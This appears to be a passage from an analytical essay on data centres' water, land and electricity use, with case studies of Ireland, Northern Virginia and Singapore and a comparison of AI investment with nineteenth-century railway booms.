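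AI's share of direct water consumption is very uncertain. Masley, in *How thirsty is AI?*, estimates 4 billion gallons for the United States in 2024 by assigning AI a share of the total. By the earlier rough calculation, AI servers used 35 terawatt-hours that year, which implies 3.3 billion gallons at the average WUE of 0.36. But Cooley and Shimabuku cite a WUE of 1.8 for AI data centres, which implies 16.6 billion gallons and would leave almost none of the total for other servers. The lower figures look more plausible nationally, although some AI sites may well use water at the higher rate.

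Forecasts differ far more. Masanet combined the highest and lowest assumptions in published work and found that US data centres could directly and indirectly consume about 107 billion to 2.6 trillion gallons of water in 2030, a 24-fold range. That is 0.35% to 8.5% of current US water consumption. The top of the range is hard to believe, because it relies partly on power plant data from 1995–2000 and assumes that most servers will still use air cooling with evaporation.

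### One data centre in a dry summer

Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, used about 1.3 billion gallons of drinking water in 2024, according to *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026). The paper calls this consumption, but it is probably withdrawal, since no site in Cooley and Shimabuku's data, which include figures from Google, consumed more than 1.01 billion gallons.

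The 1.3 billion gallons come to 3.6 million a day, or 0.0016% of US fresh withdrawals. That would cover the indoor use of 26,000 average American homes, roughly as many as Council Bluffs has. The site's water use is therefore very large for the city's water system, but negligible for the country and for the Missouri River, which carries about 20 billion gallons a day past the city.

Suppose the same data centre stood beside a small river that drops to 19 million gallons a day in a dry August. Data centres that evaporate water need most of it on hot days, and Cooley and Shimabuku report peaks of 3 to 30 times the daily average. Even at three times the average, the site would withdraw 10.7 million gallons on a hot day. That is only 0.005% of national withdrawals that day, but the site would consume 7.9 million gallons, or 42% of the river's flow. If half the flow had to stay in the river, the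 data centre would consume over 80% of the water available to all users.

Water has not been a major factor in where companies build data centres. The Water Foundation reports that two thirds of new US data centre construction since 2022 has been in areas with high water stress. A sensible developer would choose dry coolers, treated wastewater or storage tanks for such areas.

*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites Potomac River commission data showing that data centres already account for 9–12% of water consumption in the region, about 4 million gallons a day on average and 15 million at the peak. This regional share is at least 150 times their direct share nationally.

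### Wrong claims about water

The best-documented error is in *Empire of AI*, a book by the journalist Karen Hao. According to WIRED (2025), the book said that a Google data centre planned for Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could need over a thousand times as much water as the town's population. Andy Masley, who heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, questioned the number. Hao and a Chilean collaborator then found that a government document had labelled cubic metres as litres, which understated the residents' water use by a factor of a thousand.

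A rough check would have caught the mislabelled figure, which implied that each of the town's 88,000 residents used 0.16 litres of water a day, less than a glass. In the correction, Hao (2025) compares the 5.33 billion litres a year that the data centre could use with the 5.10 billion that residents used in 2019, a ratio of 1.045. The book had also cited a forecast that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water globally. Hao changed "consume" to "use" because the forecast was for withdrawals.

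The corrected ratio is still open to dispute because it assumes that Google would draw its permitted maximum of 169 litres a second all year. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts the site's water use at 0.22 times the town's and 3% of the wider municipal system that supplies it. Hao kept the maximum because any discount would be speculative and operators can ask for larger permits later. The maximum is the right figure for deciding whether to grant a permit, but it probably overstates what the site would have used in a normal year.

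A similar confusion appeared in August and September 2026. *Water Behind the Watts* (2026), by the sustainability non-profit Ceres, found that generating electricity for data centres in seven states takes 3.4 trillion gallons of fresh water a year. Trellis correctly described this as withdrawals, but *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* (Amir, 2026) presented it as water that data centres "consume". If the power plants consumed the usual 3.5% of the water they withdrew, they would consume about 120 billion gallons. Even for withdrawals, 3.4 trillion gallons is around four times what these states' share of data centres would suggest. Ceres may have counted water that flows through hydropower turbines and straight back into the river.

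Official documents contain errors too. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) puts data centres' direct use at about 2% of US water consumption, which would be 600 billion gallons a year, but it also puts direct use at 17 billion gallons.

### Land for one gigawatt

Large AI campuses need roughly 1,000 acres per gigawatt. The campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, occupies about 1,000 acres for 1.2 gigawatts, and Meta's site in Louisiana covers 2,250 acres for more than two gigawatts. Depending on the energy source, the power supply can need far more land than the data centre.

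The following estimate is for a campus that draws an average of one gigawatt over the year, with power from either an on-site gas plant or solar farms. It uses round numbers typical of American projects.

| Acres | Gas | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre site | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Power plant | 75 | 24,000 |
| Gas wells | 450 | – |
| Pipeline or power line | 300 | 900 |
| Total | about 1,800 | about 26,000 |
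| Share of land in the 48 contiguous states | 0.0001% | 0.0014% |

The solar estimate assumes that panels take up six acres per megawatt and produce 25% of their maximum output on average, so the campus needs 4 gigawatts of panels. The power line is 50 miles long, in a corridor 150 feet wide. Batteries or the wider grid supply power at night, and the estimate doesn't include storage losses.

The gas plant has 50% spare capacity and takes up 50 acres per gigawatt. It turns half of the gas's energy into electricity, so it burns about 58 billion cubic feet a year. Over 20 years it would need the output of 115 wells that yield 10 billion cubic feet each. Each pad holds eight wells and takes up 30 acres, including its roads and small pipelines. The main pipeline runs 50 miles in a corridor 50 feet wide.

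For wind power, the amount of land depends heavily on what counts as used. If the turbines averaged 40% of their maximum output, the campus would need 2.5 gigawatts of them. Their foundations and roads would take up about 2,000 acres, but the wind farms would spread over some 200,000 acres, most of which farmers could keep using.

None of these areas is large relative to the country. Under the Berkeley forecast of 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, American data centres would draw an average of 74 gigawatts. Running all of them on solar would take about 1.9 million acres, roughly the area of the country's golf courses. That equals 0.1% of the land in the contiguous 48 states, or 0.5% of the area of US cropland. Running them on gas would take about 135,000 acres. Solar-powered data centres would need an area equal to a tenth of US cropland only if they used three times as much electricity as the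 whole country uses now.

### Better measures of water

The national water share is a poor guide to whether AI is competing with people for water, because water is expensive to move and a surplus in Louisiana does not help a dry town in Arizona. The share can also fall while AI grows. Masanet notes that dry coolers could efficiently cool AI chips that can run on coolant at 45°C in most climates. Filling the closed cooling loop of a 100-megawatt data centre takes only as much water as three to eight homes use indoors in a year. Switching to such designs nationally would cut AI's direct water use without reducing its role in the economy.

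A better measure would divide data centres' water consumption in the driest month by the water their river basin can supply that month, after setting aside the flow that must stay in the river. This measure would have identified the dry-summer example. It also needs to cover the power plants, with each plant's consumption measured against the supply in its own basin. Guidi and Dominici find that direct use overlaps with water stress mainly in the western and south-central United States. They also find that 59% of the water used for electricity comes from three of 24 grid regions, and that the heaviest burdens are often in the east. A single combined figure for each state would hide both patterns.

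Water utilities also need a measure of peak demand, since they must build pipes and treatment plants for the hottest day. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* cites an estimate that data centres will need 0.7 to 1.45 billion gallons a day of new capacity. This equals 2–4% of what US public suppliers withdraw on an average day, much more than data centres' 0.06% share of consumption.

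The basin share shows where decisions about water and data centres matter most, but even a high share would not show that people had lost control. Irrigation accounts for over 90% of the US water consumption modelled by the USGS, so if farmers sold some of their water, many dry regions could supply both homes and data centres. Whether farmers sell depends on water rights and politics, and a city council can still refuse a data centre a permit or require dry coolers.

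### What land is worth

Measuring land by area counts an acre of desert the same as an acre beside a large substation. Developers want flat land with road access, fibre-optic cables and, above all, a power connection within a year or two. Suppose a county of 330,000 acres has 2,000 acres of industrial land that meets these conditions. A data centre that takes 1,000 of those acres occupies 0.3% of the county but half of the land where a new factory could open soon. The share of grid-connected industrial land would be a better measure of competition with other employers. However, the supply of this land is not a permanent limit in Korinek's sense, because utilities can build more substations.

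Land prices capture location better than either measure, and they are closer to the rent in Korinek's model. Data centres can afford to outbid almost anyone for land because it is a small part of their total cost. Even at $1 million an acre, a 1,000-acre site would cost $1 billion, less than 3% of the $41 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for a one-gigawatt campus. By comparison, US cropland averaged about $5,800 an acre in 2025.

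Land prices also respond to interest rates, planning rules and demand for housing, so researchers would need to compare sites near data centres with similar land elsewhere. Higher prices are evidence of competition for land. They benefit people who sell it at the expense of those who need to buy or rent, but only ownership records would show who receives the gains. Prices are a weaker measure of competition for water, because many utilities set rates to cover their costs rather than to reflect scarcity.

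### Data that nobody publishes

Most of the figures needed for these better measures exist but are private. Masanet says that many large operators do not disclose water use at individual sites, and that thousands of data centres owned by ordinary companies may never do so. Contracts between data centres and water utilities may restrict disclosure, according to the Congressional Research Service. Guidi and Dominici withhold the sites' locations because the data are commercially sensitive. They also had to assume the same WUE for every site, so their maps show where large data centres are near scarce water but not how much water each one uses.

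Bills before Congress in July 2026 would require data centres with a peak demand of 25 megawatts or more to report how much water they use each month and where it comes from. Monthly figures would make it possible to measure water use by basin, but they would miss daily peaks and would not separate AI from other computing.

Land data are just as incomplete. The main national land-use statistics have no category for data centres, and no public register shows how much industrial land has spare grid capacity. Counties record land sales, but developers often buy through subsidiaries with unrelated names, so anyone tracking what AI companies pay for land has to check the deeds one by one.

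## Places where data centres already take a large share

In a few places, data centres already use a fifth or more of all electricity. Researchers can check whether people there have lost control over the growth of data centres by comparing who approved it, who paid for the grid, what happened to household bills, and whether the authorities could refuse, slow or reverse it. The figures cover all data centres, not only those that run AI.

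### Ireland

Ireland has the best data because its Central Statistics Office (CSO) publishes metered electricity totals. The meter records don't label data centres, so the CSO finds them by searching for operators' names and checking what the largest customers do.

| Year | Data centres (GWh) | All other customers (GWh) | Data centres' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 23,360 | 5% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 24,548 | 8% |
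| 2021 | 4,012 | 24,493 | 14% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 24,242 | 21% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 25,324 | 23% |

Data centres accounted for 77% of the growth in Irish electricity use between 2015 and 2025. Other customers' use grew by 8% over the same period. Households used 28% of the country's electricity in 2025. If household use grew by 2% a year and data centre use by 10%, data centres would overtake households in 2028.

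Irish governments welcomed this growth, and EirGrid, the state-owned grid operator, signed the connection contracts. Its *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) puts the contracts at 2 gigawatts, mostly around Dublin, compared with peak demand of about 7.5 gigawatts across the island. EirGrid could agree to these connections without much new construction because the power lines built into Dublin in the 1970s and 1980s had room to spare. Data centres used up capacity that earlier customers had largely paid for. Little spare capacity is left, and homes that switch to electric heating and cars need more too.

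In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The law firm William Fry calls the result a de facto moratorium, although the regulator considered a moratorium inappropriate and contrary to government policy.

The regulator acted to stop new contracts when data centres' share of electricity use was 14%, but the share still rose to 23%. Data centres' electricity use grew by 91% between 2021 and 2025, presumably because companies with older contracts kept opening sites and filling them with servers.

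Irish data centres may use more electricity under their existing contracts. They drew about 875 megawatts on average in 2025, less than half of the 2 gigawatts they had contracted for. The regulator, the CRU, cites an EirGrid forecast that existing contracts will bring their use to 14.6 terawatt-hours in 2034, or 31% of national demand. That seems high, because it would mean drawing over 80% of the contracted capacity on average, whereas Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres use only about half of the grid capacity they reserve. The forecast also put Irish data centres' use in 2025 at 9.4 terawatt-hours, well above the 7.7 that the CSO found, although the two figures may not cover the same sites.

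The CRU replaced the 2021 rules in December 2025. A new data centre must now provide generators or storage, on site or nearby, to match the maximum grid power its owner requests. Within six years, it must also match at least 80% of its yearly electricity use with new renewable projects in Ireland. For example, a data centre that draws 70 megawatts on average uses 613 gigawatt-hours a year. Matching 80% of that would take about 190 megawatts of new wind turbines, if they averaged 30% of their maximum output. Because the matching is yearly, the data centre could still run entirely on gas on a windless night.

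The new rules do not reopen Dublin to new data centres. A data centre there would have to bring generators, which add to the current that surges through the network during a fault. In Dublin this current is already close to what the circuit breakers can safely interrupt, so the network can't accept the generators, and EirGrid considers the area "fully constrained". EirGrid sees room for 150 to 300 megawatts in the Galway, Limerick and Cork areas, but probably not before the mid-2030s. Developers have expressed interest in another 6 gigawatts.

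Some of the demand has moved to the gas network. The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026) reports that the regulator found 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as 2.6 million homes, more than Ireland has. The regulator warned that it would be hard to find enough gas in extreme cold. Data centres are to get cheaper gas if they accept possible interruptions. The CSO's electricity figures will probably not include any power they generate for themselves from this gas.

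Opponents and developers are both trying to change the policy. In November 2026 the regulator's lawyers defended it in the High Court against a claim that it breaches climate law (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026). A month earlier, an industry lobbyist had argued that grid connection delays were deterring investors and that the "stroke of a pen" could solve the problem (The Irish Times, *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry*, 2026).

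### Irish household bills

Ireland's electricity market pays every power station the price of the most expensive one needed at the time, which is often a gas plant. Data centres add demand day and night, so gas sets the price more often. CUSP's *The Cost of Data Centres* (2026) describes a model of this effect by Seán Fearon, based on hourly data for 2015 to 2023. Fearon estimates that data centres cost the average household €360 over those years, or about €40 a year, and all households together €715 million.

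The effect was largest when gas was expensive. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *The cost of data centre growth in Ireland* reports that data centres added 8.5% to household bills in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. It is hard to divide such an increase between data centres and fuel prices, because each increases the other's effect. Suppose that a unit of electricity costs €150 when gas sets the price and €50 otherwise, and that data centres raise the proportion of hours when gas sets the price from 80% to 90%. The average price rises from €130 to €140. If a war then doubles the gas-set price to €300, the average is €275 with data centres and €250 without them. Data centres now add €25 instead of €10, but most of the rise from €130 to €275 would have happened without them.

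Two campaign groups that oppose data centre growth commissioned Fearon's report, which is a reason for some caution. Any estimate of this kind also depends on which power plants Ireland would have had without data centres. If developers built some wind farms only because data centres had agreed to buy the power, an estimate that leaves out the data centres but keeps those wind farms would exaggerate the data centres' effect on prices.

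The chair of the regulator told a parliamentary committee that households were not bearing a "disproportionate brunt" and that data centres paid their fair share of network charges (Irish Examiner's *Customer energy bills are not bearing a 'disproportionate brunt' from data centres*). Fearon's estimate is compatible with this because it concerns the wholesale price of electricity, which data centres could raise for everybody even while paying their full share of network charges.

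Network charges are also in dispute. In *CRU plan means households pay more*, the opposition politician Lynn Boylan said a draft plan would raise these charges by up to 21% for households and small businesses and cut them by up to 18% for data centres. The Irish Times' *Households ‘put on the hook’ for cost of data centre expansion* (2026) covers a report that reached a similar conclusion about who pays. For 2025/26, the CRU approved an increase of about €29 a year for a typical household. This pays for upgrades and maintenance across the whole network, so only part of it relates to data centres.

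Taxpayers also paid for emergency power. According to the broadcaster RTÉ, an internal government memo from November 2024 said that the growth of data centres had raised concerns about security of supply, which led the state to buy generating capacity outside the normal market. The memo also mentioned population growth and the shift to electric heating and transport.

### Northern Virginia

The Northern Virginia suburbs of Washington have 13% of the world's reported data centre capacity, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission. The Electric Power Research Institute estimated that data centres used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023.

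County boards control land use in Virginia, but many projects in Loudoun County, the centre of the industry, did not need a vote because developers could build "by right" on sites where zoning allowed data centres. JLARC blames poor planning for some of the conflicts that followed. Some localities had not classified data centres as industrial, and some elected officials approved rezonings next to sensitive sites. A third of Virginia's data centres are near homes.

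Virginia encouraged the growth with a sales tax exemption for servers and other equipment, which saved the industry $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The exemption is by far the state's largest incentive for attracting business. JLARC estimates that the state gets back 48 cents in revenue for each dollar of tax it gives up. The industry supports about 74,000 jobs, but 59,000 of them depend on continued construction, and a typical finished data centre employs about 50 people.

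Counties benefit more directly, because they tax buildings and computers. Data centres provided 31% of Loudoun's local tax revenue in the 2023 fiscal year. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) puts the share at almost 40% and reports that the county has cut its property tax rate by about 30% over a decade. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) puts this year's expected revenue at $1.3 billion. Loudoun has roughly 150,000 households, so replacing all of this revenue would cost each nearly $9,000 a year.

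Marketplace argues that Loudoun has had to keep approving data centres because they pay less tax as their equipment loses value. This is only partly right because, according to JLARC, operators typically replace their equipment every five years and then pay tax on the new machines at close to full value. A county with a constant number of data centres could therefore have fairly steady revenue. It would need new sites for that revenue to grow, and revenue could fall if many operators used their servers for longer or moved out. Loudoun has set up a reserve fund for shortfalls, and most of the money in it will come from data centres.

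Competition between counties weakens their bargaining position. JLARC calculates that a Virginia county could collect from $0.4 million to $10.8 million over five years on $150 million of computer equipment, depending on its tax rates and depreciation rules. Some counties have set very low rates to attract the industry.

In March 2025, Loudoun's board voted 7–2 to end by-right approval of data centres, so every new proposal needs a special exception. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a policy brief from George Mason University, notes that the change exempts applications filed before 12 February 2025, so it does not affect projects already under way. In 2026 state legislators added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity but kept their sales tax exemption, even though about 72% of voters in one poll opposed the exemption. The state refunds anything the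 new tax raises above $600 million a year, so it would gain no further revenue from the tax once data centres used more than about 55 terawatt-hours a year.

The exemption runs until 2035, but operators that invest enough can keep it until 2040 or 2050, and Amazon's cloud business already qualifies. A future legislature would find it harder to withdraw a tax break that such a large investor had relied on.

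Power companies have less freedom to refuse. JLARC found that they can apparently delay serving a large customer if the power lines are inadequate, but it was less clear whether they can do so if there aren't enough power stations. Virginia's customer-owned electric cooperatives must by law serve data centres in their areas. By 2030, three of them could sell 80% or more of their electricity to data centres. If one large data centre failed to pay its bill, the cooperative's other customers would have to cover the loss, and the cooperative could go bankrupt.

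### Virginia's bills and the regional power auctions

JLARC found that Virginia's data centres were paying the full cost of serving them in 2024. Its consultant calculated that at Dominion, the state's largest power company, the customer class that includes most data centres should pay 26% of generation costs and 18% of transmission costs. Dominion was charging that class 26% and 16%.

Future growth is a bigger problem for households. In the past, new customers did not usually raise other people's bills, because they arrived gradually and the grid had spare capacity. Data centres now need so many new power stations and lines that all customers would pay some of the cost. JLARC estimates that by 2040 data centres would add $14 to $37 a month to the generation and transmission part of a typical Dominion household's bill, which was $90 in 2023. The lower figure assumes utilities can meet only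 half of the growth in demand. Both figures exclude inflation and grid projects not due to data centres, so they are much smaller than Dominion's forecast of the total increase in bills.

Since then, Virginia's utility regulator has created a separate rate class for users of 25 megawatts or more. A data centre that contracts for 100 megawatts must pay for at least 85 megawatts of transmission and distribution and 60 megawatts of generation for 14 years, even if it uses less. This protects other customers if AI demand is lower than expected. It does less about regional power prices, which data centres affect by using a lot of electricity.

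The best evidence on that price comes from auctions held by PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. The auctions set what PJM pays power stations to be available during peak demand. These payments are separate from the costs of fuel and local power lines, so they are somewhat easier to interpret than household bills. In the July 2024 auction, the price for most of the region rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt per day. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $23.1 billion of the $47.2 billion total cost of that auction and the next two to data centres, including some not yet built. Power station closures and a new, stricter method for judging power stations' reliability also contributed to the higher costs.

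Data centres can have such a large effect because everybody pays the same price. Suppose other customers need 100 gigawatts and the price is $50 per megawatt per day, so they pay $5 million a day. Data centres then add 4 gigawatts, which forces PJM to accept more expensive offers, and the price rises to $250. The data centres pay $1 million a day, and everyone else pays $25 million for the same 100 gigawatts. Most of the extra money goes to the owners of existing power stations, much as rent goes to landowners in Korinek's model. New power stations could bring the price down.

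A home that needs 3 kilowatts of capacity would cost its supplier about $32 a year at the old price and $296 at the new one. Much of this increase doesn't reach Dominion's customers, because the company owns many power stations and so receives the high price as well as paying it. After the governor of Pennsylvania filed a complaint, PJM agreed to a price cap, which holds down bills but doesn't add generating capacity. Both of the following auctions hit the cap.

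### Singapore

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, before developers had signed up for as much future growth there as they had in Ireland. It resumed approvals in 2022 but made companies compete for limited capacity. In 2023 the authorities chose four proposals totalling about 80 megawatts, favouring energy efficiency and economic benefits. In 2024 they promised room for at least 300 megawatts more.

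Singapore's national government decides how much data centre capacity to allow, and the state owns most of the land. No local government depends on data centres to fund its schools. A state-owned company runs the grid and recovers its costs from all users. About 95% of Singapore's electricity comes from gas, nearly all of it imported, so household bills mostly follow gas prices, and any effect of data centres on those bills is hard to detect.

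Singapore could therefore refuse or slow growth nationally and decide later how much to allow. But it could not limit total computing in the region, and many developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia. JLARC expects something similar if Virginia slows construction. Data centres could move to other states in the PJM region and still raise Virginians' electricity prices.

### The claim that opposition starts at 5%

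The IDCA, the think tank behind the 6% estimate for American data centres, claims that public opposition rises significantly and governments turn from incentives to regulation once data centres use about 5% of a country's electricity. Computer Weekly reports that the IDCA considers 6.25% a practical limit on growth in developed countries, because local opposition and political action stop or slow so many projects above that share. Storrow notes that the IDCA's report raises the possibility of new barriers in countries such as the United States.

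The claim rests on few cases. In the IDCA's ranking, data centres' share is above 5% in only 11 countries and territories: Singapore, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Denmark, Ireland, Estonia, Luxembourg, Germany, Hong Kong, the United States and Australia. Seven of them are also above the supposed cap.

The percentages are unreliable. The IDCA puts Ireland at 8.2%, about a third of the official figure. It puts Singapore at 19.5%, while Singapore's government gave 7% for 2020, and growth since then is unlikely to explain the gap. Computer Weekly's article has two figures for Germany, 9.5% and 6.1%, and two for the United Kingdom, 5.8% and 3.6%, so the United Kingdom could be above or below the threshold.

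Ireland and Virginia do not fit the claim. Ireland's data centres reached 5% of metered electricity in 2015, six years before the regulator's restrictions. They passed 6.25% in 2017 and have more than quadrupled their electricity use since. In Virginia, data centres already used about a quarter of the state's electricity in 2023, yet 69% of respondents in a *Washington Post*–Schar School poll cited by GMU CARE were comfortable with a new data centre in their community. That share fell to 35% in 2026.

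Opposition can also start where the share is very low. In April 2026 Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium on new data centres, according to Fortune (2026), though the state has few of them. People there may have been reacting to a specific proposal, to high electricity bills or to news from other states.

The countries above 5% differ in many other ways that could explain the amount of opposition. Ireland has a small grid with limited connections to its neighbours, and Singapore has very little land. The IDCA suggests that nuclear power may ease the constraints in countries such as France. Opponents are often neighbours who object to noise, power lines and the loss of farmland, which depend on where the data centres are rather than on the national share. With 11 cases and this many differences, it would also be easy to find a threshold at 4% or 8% after the fact. A better test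 would set the threshold in advance and compare local areas on both sides of it, using metered electricity and a consistent count of blocked projects.

There is no consistent count yet of the data centres that local opponents have blocked or delayed. Fortune reports at least 16 in the United States in 2025, together worth $64 billion. The IEA cites a higher count for a single quarter of that year, so the two can't both be complete counts of the same thing.

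### Backlash and dependence

These cases can be read as showing that people are still in control. Voters complained, and governments in all three places then changed the rules. Ireland stopped most new connections, Virginia made large users commit to paying for grid capacity, and Singapore stopped and restarted growth when it chose to. Loudoun's vote is the most impressive example, because the county restricted the industry that pays for over a third of its budget.

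The other reading is that dependence on data centres makes them hard to refuse. Their tax revenue can make a local government reluctant to restrict them, just as oil revenue can make a national government reluctant to restrict drilling. The companies that built them also have contracts, and the utilities that serve them have debts to repay. A retired teacher in Loudoun told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop data centres. Many of her neighbours would not, and a county used to the revenue would have to raise taxes or cut services without it.

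The evidence supports the first reading for new projects and the second for existing ones. All three places could refuse new data centres, though doing so had some drawbacks. But none of the measures described here forces an existing data centre to use less electricity, and both Ireland and Loudoun let projects already under way continue. People therefore have the least control when they want to reverse earlier decisions. In Ireland, anyone counting signed contracts would have seen the growth coming several years earlier than someone tracking data centres' share of electricity.

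A government could still reverse the growth by taxing or restricting replacement servers, but nobody has tested this on a large scale. In September, a parliamentary committee heard a forecast that data centres could use about 35% of Irish electricity by 2035 (The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026)). This suggests that reversing the growth would become harder for Ireland each year.

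These are also conflicts between groups of people, with technology companies, their customers and county treasuries on one side and neighbours and bill payers on the other. They show how a democracy deals with a powerful industry. We can learn little from them about a future in which AI systems control resources for themselves, except that governments may find it easier to refuse something early.

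A local share does not show who benefits from the computing. Ireland's data centres used about 1,400 kilowatt-hours per resident in 2025, roughly two and a half times the American figure for 2024. The Irish do not use that much more email and AI than Americans, but their data centres serve customers in many countries, who get most of the services without paying Irish electricity bills.

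## Earlier investment booms and war economies

The data centre boom is still growing, so nobody knows how easily people could reverse it. In several earlier episodes, one use took a large share of a country's output. Those episodes have ended, and historians know who made the decisions and how long the effects lasted.

| Episode | Peak share of national output | What the share covers | Who decided |
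|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | about 7% | railway investment | private investors, with Parliament's permission |
| US railways, 1871 | about 6% | railway investment | companies and their lenders, with public land and loans |
| US telecoms, 2000 | 1.2% | telecoms investment | companies and their lenders |
| US war effort, 1944 | about 38% | all defence spending | the federal government |
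| Soviet industrialisation, 1937 | about a quarter | all investment | the Communist Party leadership |

The shares don't all measure the same thing. Most US defence spending went on weapons, supplies and soldiers' pay rather than lasting capital, and the Soviet figure includes housing and farm machinery as well as steelworks.

### Britain's railway mania

Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) describes the British Railway Mania of the 1840s as, by many measures, the largest technology mania in history. Railway investment peaked at about £44 million in 1847, when the national government's budget was about £50 million. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* puts the peak at 7% of GDP and half of all investment in the country.

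Almost all the money came from private individuals, but railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 805 miles of line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Spending peaked a year after approvals, so approvals were an earlier sign of the boom, much as signed grid contracts were in Ireland.

Households mainly lost savings. Investors usually paid for railway shares in instalments, and companies could demand the rest long after the enthusiasm had gone. Traffic fell far short of promoters' forecasts. Revenue per mile dropped by more than a third between 1844 and 1850, and an index of railway shares fell 64% from the summer of 1845 to the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares, originally priced at £50, had once reached £120 and were down to £20.

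The boom ended slowly. Parliament approved only eight miles of new line in 1850, but investment that year was still higher than in any year before 1845. Companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it. Odlyzko puts the total cost at 15–20% of a year's GDP in one paper, but the 2010 paper puts it at the equivalent of $4 trillion in the American economy of 2010, which would be more than a quarter of a year's GDP.

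In 1844, Parliament gave the government an option to buy new railway lines after 21 years. No government used it, and most railways stayed in private hands until 1948.

### Where the 6% for American railways comes from

Comparisons between AI and American railways often put railway spending at 6% of GDP. The analyst Paul Kedrosky used this figure in 2025, and it also appears in a table by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz. Willison (2025) quotes Kedrosky's conclusion that AI data centre spending was around 20% of the railway peak.

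Van Nieuwerburgh, however, writes that a data centre buildout averaging 3.6% of GDP would exceed every major American infrastructure boom, including the railways. The March draft of the paper gives the averages behind an earlier version of this claim: 2.4% of GDP for railways in 1865–1890, 1.1% for electrification in 1905–1925, 1.6% for interstate highways in 1956–1973 and 0.8% for telecoms in 1996–2003.

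The 6% and 2.4% figures can both be right, because the first is for a single year and the second is an average over 26 years. Ulmer (1960), in *Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities*, estimated the railways' capital spending for every year from 1870 to 1950. Justin Fox, in a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, divided Ulmer's figures by GDP estimates from the website MeasuringWorth. He got an average of 2.4% for the 1870s and 1880s, with a peak of nearly 6% near the beginning. Van Nieuwerburgh's draft gives no source for its 2.4%, but both figures probably come from Ulmer's data.

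Another set of national figures provides a check on this. *Gallman's Annual Product Series, 1834–1909* (Gallman and Rhode, 2020) gives yearly estimates of gross national product (GNP), which is close to GDP. In 1871 the railways spent $429 million, or 6.0% of the $7,135 million GNP. In the same data, the average share over longer periods is much lower.

| Period | Railway investment as a share of GNP |
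|---|---|
| 1871 | 6.0% |
| 1870–1874 | 4.3% |
| 1870–1877 | 3.2% |
| 1870–1889 | 2.6% |

The projection for AI covers eight years, so the fairest comparison is with eight years of railway building. AI's 3.6% is only slightly above the railways' 3.2% for the eight years from 1870. Ulmer's data begin in the middle of the boom, however, and those eight years include a long slump after the financial panic of 1873. An eight-year period centred on 1871 could have an average as high as AI's.

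So Van Nieuwerburgh's claim holds for the averages in the paper, but not for peak years. Columbia Business School mixed the two up when it wrote, in its summary of the March draft, that AI investment averaging 2.8% of GDP would be larger than the railway boom "at its peak". In *The AI spending boom terrifies me* (2026), the historian Liaquat Ahamed puts the 1870s boom at 2–3% of GDP, which also fits an average over several years better than a peak.

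### How reliable the 6% is

Nobody recorded how much American railways spent in 1871. Ulmer's earliest sample is from 1873, when companies owning 23% of the railways' assets by value spent $77 million. Ulmer scaled this up to $341 million for the whole industry. For 1870 to 1872, Ulmer multiplied the miles of track added each year by an index of construction costs, and assumed that the ratio of total spending to this product was the same as in 1873. This method is rough because railways also buy locomotives and start paying for a line well before it opens.

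Ulmer tested the method on 1912–1928, when railways reported their actual spending. The estimates were wrong by 12% on average and by 46% in the worst year, and they moved in the wrong direction in seven of 16 years. An error of 12% would put the 1871 share between 5.3% and 6.7%, even if the GNP figure were exact. Averaging over nine years cut the largest error to 10%. *Trends and Cycles in Capital Formation by United States Railroads* (Ulmer, 1954) had used five-year averages for the same reason. The first five-year average, centred on 1872, is $318 million, or about 4% of GNP.

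The GNP figure is not exact either. Gallman designed the series for calculating ten-year averages and warned other economists not to treat the yearly figures as reliable. The series rises by 14% from 1871 to 1872. If GNP had grown in a straight line from 1869 to 1879, the railways' share in 1871 would be 5.6%. MeasuringWorth's series has similar problems. Nobody defined GDP before the 1930s, so figures for earlier years had to be estimated afterwards. Williamson explains in *Sources and Techniques Used in the Construction of Annual GDP, 1790-1928* that the series relies on estimates for every tenth year and fills in the years between them, partly by assuming steady growth.

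American railways probably took about 4% of national output for several years in the early 1870s, and perhaps 5–7% in the peak year.

### Railway power after the boom

Railway companies and their lenders chose most of the routes, but governments helped them heavily. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that the first transcontinental railway depended on government support. Congress gave railways about 130 million acres of public land. Many towns borrowed money to attract a railway, and some residents paid taxes for lines that companies never finished. Native Americans lost far more, because they depended on land to which the railways brought settlers.

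Railway investment fell from 6% of GNP in 1871 to 1.3% in 1875. Fox finds that after a second boom in the early 1880s and a financial crisis in 1893, the share fell to 0.3% of GDP.

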